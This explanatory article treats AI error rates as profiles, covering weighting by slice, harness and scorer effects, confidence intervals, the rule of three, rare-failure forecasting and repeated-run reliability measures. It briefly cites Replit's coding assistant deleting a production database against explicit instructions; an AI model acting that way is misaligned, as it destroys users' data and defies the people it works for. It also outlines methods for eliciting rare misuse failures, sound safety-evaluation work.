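# AI error rates as profiles: measuring how error varies, finding failure modes by testing, and comparing AI with human error

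## What an error rate measures and what it leaves out

The error rate of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the share of its attempts that a scorer counts as wrong. If a system answers 1,000 exam questions and 50 of its answers don't match the answer key, its error rate is 5%. Developers more often publish accuracy, the share counted as correct, which here is 95%. Most such figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Others, such as crashes per million miles of driving, come from records of systems in use. Companies use these figures to choose between products, and regulators use them to decide which systems need a closer look.

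An AI system's error rate is an average that depends on the system and on four choices: which tasks to include, how much weight to give each task, what conditions to run the system under, and what to count as an error. Changing any of these can change the error rate even if the system stays the same. An error profile is therefore a better description, because it shows how the error rate, the kinds of error and the harm they cause vary across tasks and conditions.

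### Tasks and their weights

A task distribution is the mix of tasks, with their frequencies, over which one takes the average. A slice is a subset of cases that share a describable feature, such as questions in Spanish or scans from one hospital, so that one can measure the error on them separately. If the slices cover every case without overlapping, the overall error rate is

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

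where eᵢ is the error rate on slice i and wᵢ is that slice's share of all cases.

Suppose a system is 99% accurate on routine cases and 60% accurate on unusual ones. In an office where 90% of cases are routine, it errs on 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9% of them. In an office where half the cases are unusual, the same system errs on 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%. Even in the first office, about four in five errors come from unusual cases, so a manager who samples only typical cases will see almost none of those errors.

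The mix of cases can also reverse a ranking. A rival system that errs on 6% of cases, usual or unusual, looks worse than the 4.9% system in the quieter office but far better in the other one. The two systems have the same error rate when unusual cases make up about 13% of the work.

Real benchmarks behave in much the same way. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) took 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models and sorted each benchmark's questions into clusters on which a given model behaved alike. Their measure, Harmony, is the entropy (evenness) of the clusters' masses, on a scale from 0 to 1. A cluster's mass is its share of the questions multiplied by a factor that shrinks quickly as the model's accuracy there departs from its overall accuracy. When they removed some of the questions that were too similar, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with high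 Harmony, hardly changed, while accuracy on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, often shifted by a statistically significant amount. Some of the larger shift may come from a heavier cut, because their procedure removed more questions from benchmarks with low Harmony. Stronger evidence comes from two small models whose error profiles changed during training even though their overall accuracy changed only slightly. Their Harmony rose steadily after an early dip.

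When the slices are groups of people, the average also raises a question of fairness. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) points out that a facial recognition system can be highly accurate overall and still have quite different error rates for particular groups, and that in law enforcement the harm from errors also falls unevenly. Reporting error by subgroup became standard practice after studies in 2018 and 2019 found high error rates in specific groups. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns AI-generated survey respondents, recommends reporting the worst group's figure alongside the average, since members of that group are the most likely to suffer from an error. That seems a sensible minimum wherever the groups are large enough to measure.

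### Conditions

A condition is anything that can change while the task stays the same, such as the wording of the request, the tools available, the answer format or the random seed. For language models that act over many steps, one of the most important conditions is the harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and controls how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it.

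In September 2026 the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The first kept only the notes that the model chose to carry forward. The second preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the same maximum reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% in the first harness and 98.6% in the second. Its best score in the second harness at any setting was 99.9%. (The score reflects how few actions the model needed compared with people, so 62.7% does not mean that it failed 37.3% of the games.) OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to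 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the foundation's own runs showed a similar effect.

Readers who don't know the test conditions can badly misread a result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two figures came from different harnesses, and TNW had run the comparison itself.

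### The scorer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, ran GPT-6 Astra on 657 simulated office workflows and scored the same attempts in two ways. Astra scored 68.5% when it got partial credit for each objective it completed and zero for any workflow in which it broke a rule. It scored 41.6%, an error rate of 58.4%, when a workflow counted as a success only if Astra met every objective and broke no rules. The partial-credit score suits a user who will check the work and finish it by hand, but the 58.4% error rate is more relevant to someone who plans to leave the system unattended.

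A measured error rate can also include mistakes in the benchmark. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models on a customer-service benchmark. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was markedly higher across the models on the 26 sound tasks, so some of the apparent error came from the benchmark.

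Some changes of scorer have a smaller effect. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test, most systems' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point.

### What kind of error, and how bad

Two systems can have the same error rate on the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same scorer, and still fail in different ways. Say each fails on one attempt in ten. One fails now and then on any task, and a second try usually succeeds. The other fails every time on the same tenth of the tasks. The first system's errors are random, since whether an attempt fails varies from one run of a task to the next, while the second's are systematic, since they recur whenever the same circumstances do. A systematic error is called a failure mode when someone can identify the circumstances that produce it, such as dates in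 an unfamiliar format. Repeating a task helps with random errors but not with a failure mode, though a user who knows about the failure mode can route those cases elsewhere.

Most actual systems get some questions consistently wrong and others wrong only some of the time. *New Report* (2026), the announcement of a statistical study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a measured example. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid, but the pattern of errors differed. On the tables, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, and the questions varied a good deal in difficulty. The logic problems were more alike in difficulty, and the results on any one of them were less steady.

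An error rate doesn't measure severity, the amount of harm an error does. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 tasks and get 20 wrong, so both have an error rate of 2%. One writes 20 dates in the wrong format, and a clerk quickly corrects them. The other deletes 20 files that nobody had backed up. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions.

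An error rate weighted by harm can still obscure the difference between minor and serious failures. Rabanser and colleagues score breaches of a system's rules as 1 minus the probability of a breach times its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If every error by the two imaginary systems counts as a breach, the one that causes a clerk minor trouble scores 0.995 and the one that deletes files scores 0.98, a gap that is small compared with the difference in harm. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because an average can hide rare disasters. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use the same product as a simple measure of risk. They add that the severity of failures in AI agents (systems that take actions as well as giving answers) is often heavy-tailed, with many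 harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. Reporting frequency and severity side by side is safer than multiplying them.

### Estimate, prediction and guarantee

People use "error rate" to mean an estimate, a prediction or a guarantee, which are claims of very different strength. An estimate summarises observed results on a sample, such as a model getting 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. A prediction concerns attempts not yet observed, perhaps in a new setting. A guarantee is a bound that somebody promises in advance.

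*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST study mentioned above, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test includes only a selection of those questions. One model can therefore do clearly better than another on a test without the evidence showing that it is better at that kind of question.

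Error rates by slice make it possible to predict a system's overall error rate in a new workplace. If a third office expects 25% of its cases to be unusual, the system in the earlier example should err on 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 40% = 10.75% of that office's cases. Knowing only the overall rate of 4.9% would not be enough to make this prediction, which also assumes that the system will do as well on the new office's routine and unusual cases as it did on the old ones.

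Older branches of engineering offer guarantees that benchmark scores do not. Rabanser and colleagues mention the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which designers must work to before an aircraft carries passengers. Pan and colleagues hold that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence gathered within that range. They tie a reported incident rate to a dated specification of how it was measured, and do not treat it as a property of the model alone. If the developer changes the model, the instructions or the tools, the old evidence may no longer hold and the affected parts need testing again. This standard is demanding for products that change every few weeks, but it is hard to see what a promise of reliability would mean without it.

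### The case for a single figure

A single figure is still useful, partly because it is cheaper to produce than a full profile, which few buyers can pay for on every product they consider. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra cover six reasoning settings in two harnesses, and the listed costs of those twelve scores total about $359,000, for one model on one benchmark. Single figures can also be compared across models when they come from a common procedure. ARC Prize keeps its plainer harness for this reason, and tests every provider's model through the same minimal interface.

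The best argument for a single overall score is that scores on different tests rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found that one underlying component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores across 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, though for only 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites 66% from an earlier study of 591 models. A model that beats another on one test will usually beat it on the next, so it makes sense for a buyer who knows nothing else to start with the overall ranking. Artificial Analysis publishes a weighted average of benchmark scores, its Intelligence Index, which it calls the most useful synthesis in existence while conceding that it may not apply to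 every use.

Rankings also seem to stay fairly stable when scores change. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, more specific instructions raised every model's score on a summarisation task. The order of the 15 models stayed fairly similar across three versions of the instructions, and it was more stable for a composite of several measures (a rank correlation of 0.683, where 1 means an identical order) than for any one measure (at most 0.615). This is only one task, but it fits the general pattern that a single figure is more useful for ranking systems than for estimating how often any of them will fail.

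Even ranking models by a single score loses some information. Zhu also tried to predict each model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. With the best-fitting methods, several components predicted modestly better than one, although a different family of methods reversed the result. About half of the variation in the main component followed the models' release dates, so part of what looks like general ability is newness. The weights in a composite can also be arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its influence on the paper's own capability scale.

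Systems with equal totals can also differ in what they do well. On the September 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but Astra was ahead on work in a computer terminal and Fable on scientific coding. On a later version, the French model Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, while the category scores that Sebastian Raschka lists beside that total range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work. The total would mislead someone who wants help with science.

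To get from such a figure to a profile takes several kinds of evidence, and each answers a different question:

- Statistical theory: how far can the true error rate lie from the rate in a finite test?
- Repeated runs and altered conditions: does the same task fail again, and does it fail when only the wording or the tools change?
- Models of difficulty: which demands of a task make failure more likely?
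- Analysis of recorded failures: what do the cases that went wrong have in common?
- Tests built to provoke failure: does a suspected failure mode exist, and what sets it off?
- Field data: how often do errors occur per mile, query or scan in real use?
- Comparisons with people: how often do people fail at the same tasks, and do they fail on the same ones?

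## What a finite test can prove about an error rate

If a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, another 1,000 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different error rate. To estimate how different, statisticians usually start by treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The true error rate is the rate over that population, and the test result is an estimate of it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this approach to language models.

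### The interval around a measured rate

If the n questions are independent draws and every answer is either right or wrong, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. Write ê for the measured error rate. Its standard error, roughly the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one, is

SE = √(ê(1 − ê)/n)

and the textbook 95% confidence interval is ê ± 1.96 × SE. For 50 errors in 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points and the interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4%. The 95% is a property of the method: if many evaluators drew fresh questions and each computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Precision is expensive, because n sits under a square root and an interval half as wide takes four times as many questions.

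The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which resembles the binomial only when the test is large and errors aren't too rare. If a model makes one error on 20 questions, the formula gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, though an error rate can't be negative. If the model makes no errors, the interval has zero width, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model never errs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

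Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate under which the observed result would not be surprising, with surprise measured using the standard error implied by that candidate rate. For one error in 20, it runs from 0.9% to 23.6%. The Bayesian version treats all error rates as equally likely at first, then updates on the results to give a Beta(1 + errors, 1 + correct answers) distribution for the true rate. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, the choice of interval hardly matters, as they acknowledge. But many demanding benchmarks are much smaller because expert-written questions are expensive. One they cite, from the AIME mathematics competition, has 15 problems.

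Comparing two models can take a large test. Giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one helps, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and the shared effect cancels out. In one of Miller's worked examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no run-to-run variation, an evaluator still needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap. With 198 questions, one answer to each and some run-to-run variation, the smallest gap an evaluator could detect with the same probability is 13.2 points.

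The right interval also depends on whether the evaluator wants benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The textbook interval accounts for chance in which questions were included in the test, so NIST found it too wide for benchmark accuracy. The interval is valid for generalized accuracy, but NIST narrowed it with a generalized linear mixed model, which jointly estimates each AI model's skill and each question's difficulty. NIST applied this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The added precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators have some ways to check.

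### Related questions

Benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, which breaks the assumption of independence. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage carry less information than ten on different passages. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. On results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error for DROP was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary standard error. The clustered error was nearly double the ordinary one for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only 10% larger for RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage.

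Survey statisticians have a compact formula for the cost of grouping. If each group contains m questions and the scores within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall score grows by a factor called the design effect:

deff = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests this formula on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into a template with many variants. A small language model's score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide as before, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time. With Qiu's estimate of ρ = 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the 100 related problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

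The penalty is much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where 40 tasks from two repositories give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Corrections computed from the test itself can still fail when the test has very few groups. Qiu computed intervals by resampling whole repositories, but when all 40 tasks came from one repository, the interval never contained the true score, because a single repository provides no information about how repositories differ. Intervals that used a ρ estimated beforehand from other systems' results contained the true score 94–95% of the time.

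None of these methods is new, so there is little excuse for publishing a benchmark score without an interval. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for such calculations, acknowledges that every routine in it is decades old.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent runs. Each run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound, find the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

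(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

By this rule, 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 clean runs. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so an evaluator who allows for one failure needs roughly 475 runs to claim "below 1%". A developer who repairs the fault can start again with 300 fresh runs, but one who just restarts the test until a clean streak appears has no valid bound.

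Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They cite a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the rule of three puts the misgrading rate below 0.11% with 95% confidence.

A clean test is also weaker evidence about the future than it looks. Under the Bayesian method described above, the probability that n clean runs will be followed by another n clean runs is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A company whose agent completes 300 tasks without a failure should therefore expect a roughly even chance of at least one failure in the next 300. It can expect better odds only if it had other reasons to think the failure rate was low.

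### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand.

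Butler and Finelli also looked for ways round the problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, still needed too much testing. Running several separately written versions of a program and comparing their outputs would give very low failure rates if the versions failed independently, but establishing independence at such low rates by experiment would also take too much testing.

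*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) likewise concluded that some dependability requirements are too strict for anyone to demonstrate that software meets them. It added that developers of the most critical software don't usually supply a rigorous demonstration of its dependability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to show that way.

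Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 RAND Corporation study, *Driving to Safety*. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Crashes without deaths are much more common, so a fleet can establish their rates far sooner.

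All these results concern testing alone. Engineers can also appeal to mathematical proofs, simple backup systems and long experience with similar designs. Such arguments are harder to make for a neural network, whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line. But a developer can run a language model hundreds of thousands of times in parallel, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 is achievable, at least where a program can easily check the outputs.

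Even that bound may be too loose for a popular product. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

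In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour when given that query. A query with a probability of 0.1% will almost always look safe if an evaluator tries it once, but it is riskier than one with a probability of 0.0001%.

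The forecast uses only the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least that high. Extending the line predicts the score of the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, the relationship is approximately a straight line.

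Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method underestimated the probability for the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

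These forecasts depend on strong assumptions. Queries in use must come from the same distribution as the test queries, the tail must have the Gumbel shape, and the test must reach far enough into the tail for its top ten scores to show the slope. The experiments checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test had, so a forecast for billions of queries would be untested. Most of the misuse experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence because that took little compute, though a smaller experiment with freely sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts. The forecasts have no uncertainty estimates, so they are useful as warnings but can't replace an upper bound.

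Another approach is to make the failure more common, measure its rate, and use that to estimate the rate in the unaltered model. Reichherzer and colleagues studied models that developers had fine-tuned (trained further) to avoid a particular mistake. In their main example, the model has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality check. Two thousand runs usually produced no failures. The researchers compared the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models gave to each next piece of text, then shifted the probabilities in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning until failures became common. From those failures, they estimated the altered model's failure rate and how quickly it changed as the probabilities shifted, then extended the trend back to the fine-tuned model.

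In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. For one family of fine-tuned models, about 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000. The method needs full access to both versions of the model and a trend that stays steady all the way back to the normal model. It estimates a failure rate for specified prompts, whereas the forecasts by Jones and colleagues concern the worst of many queries.

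Other methods reweight results instead of extending a line. In importance sampling, an evaluator draws from an altered model that fails more often and weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's kinds of failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

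### Errors made by the scorer

So far the scorer has been perfect. Suppose instead that a system's true error rate is 2%, and that its grader catches 95% of wrong answers but also fails 3% of correct ones. The measured error rate is

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.019 + 0.0294 ≈ 4.8%

which is more than twice the true rate. About six in ten of the recorded errors are correct answers that the grader failed. A perfect system would still show an error rate of 3%, and a larger test would only produce a narrower interval around the wrong number.

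The same grader barely distorts the measured rate when errors are common. If the true rate is 30%, the measured rate is 30.6%. At low rates, the grader hides real differences between systems. A system with a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 3.9%, so it would look only about a fifth better than a system with a true rate of 2%, despite making half as many errors.

An evaluator who knows the grader's own error rates can reverse the calculation. If the grader catches a share s of wrong answers and fails a share f of correct ones, then

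true rate = (measured rate − f)/(s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0484 − 0.03)/(0.95 − 0.03) = 2%. The same measurement would imply a true rate of only 0.9% if the grader fails 4% of correct answers, and about 3.1% if it fails 2% of them. Correcting a low error rate therefore requires testing the grader on enough correct answers to estimate f precisely.

Missed errors also weaken the bound given by the rule of three. If a grader never marks a correct answer wrong but catches only half of the wrong answers, 300 runs with no recorded failure support an upper bound of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%.

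SWE-bench Verified shows how large scorer error can be in practice. The benchmark scores a program by running a set of tests on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed only those tasks would have a measured error rate of 16.4%, even if all its code was correct. (OpenAI chose tasks with many failures, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362.)

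The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can make their measured error rate lower than it would be on new work. Flawed tests have the opposite effect, but the two don't cancel out predictably, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Flawed tests matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

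### The cases that a bound covers

A bound on an error rate applies only to the distribution that the evaluator sampled. Suppose a system fails on every handwritten form but handles everything else correctly, and handwritten forms make up one in 1,000 cases in the population used for testing. A test of 300 random cases has a 74% chance of including no handwritten forms and therefore finding no errors. That result supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, which is true for this population, where the actual rate is 0.1%. But in an office where a tenth of the forms are handwritten, the system would fail on 10% of cases.

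The same limit applies to slices. If 300 clean runs are divided evenly among ten kinds of task, each kind has only 30 runs, and the upper bound on its error rate is about 10%. Running one prompt 300 times bounds the error rate only for that prompt. An evaluator who searches hundreds of slices for a bad one will find some that look bad by chance.

Random sampling offers even less protection against an attacker, who picks inputs that cause failures. A system that fails on one input in a million is safe enough for a user who chooses inputs at random, but not if an attacker can find a failing input and use it repeatedly.

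### Declared accuracy in EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers must declare that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

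The requirement to describe circumstances is useful because it brings the declaration closer to an error profile than a single figure would. But neither article sets a numerical threshold or requires a confidence interval. A provider could declare 99% accuracy after finding 3 errors in 300 cases, although the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. The Act requires providers to record their test data, procedures and results in technical documentation, but that documentation is for regulators. A buyer who has only the instructions may have to ask how many cases the provider tested, where they came from and how often the scorer was wrong.

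## Running the same task again and under changed conditions

One of the two 90% accurate systems described earlier always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, and the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any task. Running each task several times will show which is which, but adding more tasks won't.

Suppose an evaluator picks a task at random and runs it five times. The first system always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it has a 90% chance of succeeding on all five runs. The second has a 90% chance on each run of any task, so its chance of five successes is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. If one success is enough, the second system does better. Its chance is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, while the first system's stays at 90% because extra attempts don't help with tasks it always fails. A programmer who can generate five versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests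 would therefore prefer the second system. The first would suit a company that runs the same payroll job every month, once the company has checked that the job isn't one the system always fails.

### Measures based on repeated runs

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k ("pass hat k"). Both are averages over tasks. Programmers already used pass@k for code generation when Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every attempt may affect a customer. If an evaluator runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the estimates are

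pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. Squaring the success rate of 80% would give 64%, and that shortcut is too high on average.

Outcome consistency is a related measure that doesn't depend on a choice of k. If p is the chance of success on a task, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)², and outcome consistency is the mean of this over all tasks. It is 1 for the first system and (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 for the second. A system that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure should be reported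 with accuracy. Estimates from few runs tend to be slightly too high. With five runs per task, the second system would score 0.71 on average.

τ-bench, the benchmark that Yao and colleagues built, simulates a customer-service desk. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. On the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always succeeded or always failed on each task, pass^8 would have been 61%. The actual figure lies well inside that range, so GPT-4o had both kinds of error.

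### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues combined outcome consistency with eleven other metrics and grouped all twelve into four dimensions that recur in the safety practices of aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
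| | Action types | Similarity of the mix of actions in different runs |
| | Action order | Similarity of the sequence of actions in different runs |
| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and field names change |
| | Wording | The same ratio when instructions are paraphrases |
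| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations that occur |

An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks need checking. An agent that states 60% confidence after every success and 50% after every failure is poorly calibrated, but a user who knew this could identify every failure. The Brier score rewards both qualities. Pan and colleagues would also count it as a success when an agent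 recognises that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out of the average and treat it as a separate constraint that an agent has to meet. An average that included safety could hide a rare disaster. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of the three dimensions and causes a catastrophe on one task in 100. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.8 to about 0.85.

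OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the study's 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 questions from GAIA and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. GAIA questions require an assistant to browse the web, read files or run code. For the wording tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typing errors. Other tests changed data formats or injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

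Repeated runs differed even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text, and at zero it should always choose the most probable one. But small rounding differences, which depend partly on what else a server is processing, can change that choice and, with it, the rest of the run.

### Results for 15 models

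Over about 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, as agents often failed on some runs of a task they solved on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Agents also tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but take them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

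Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Newer models could estimate their overall success rate there better without being better at identifying the tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved, but all the agents were still overconfident. Setting aside low-confidence answers worked modestly better than setting aside answers at random for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but no better for the other agents. A company that plans to send only doubtful cases to a human reviewer therefore needs to test discrimination on its own tasks.

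Most models tolerated technical faults and changed data formats, but sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely. Paraphrasing had little effect on most leading models on τ-bench but a large effect on several models on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different web search.

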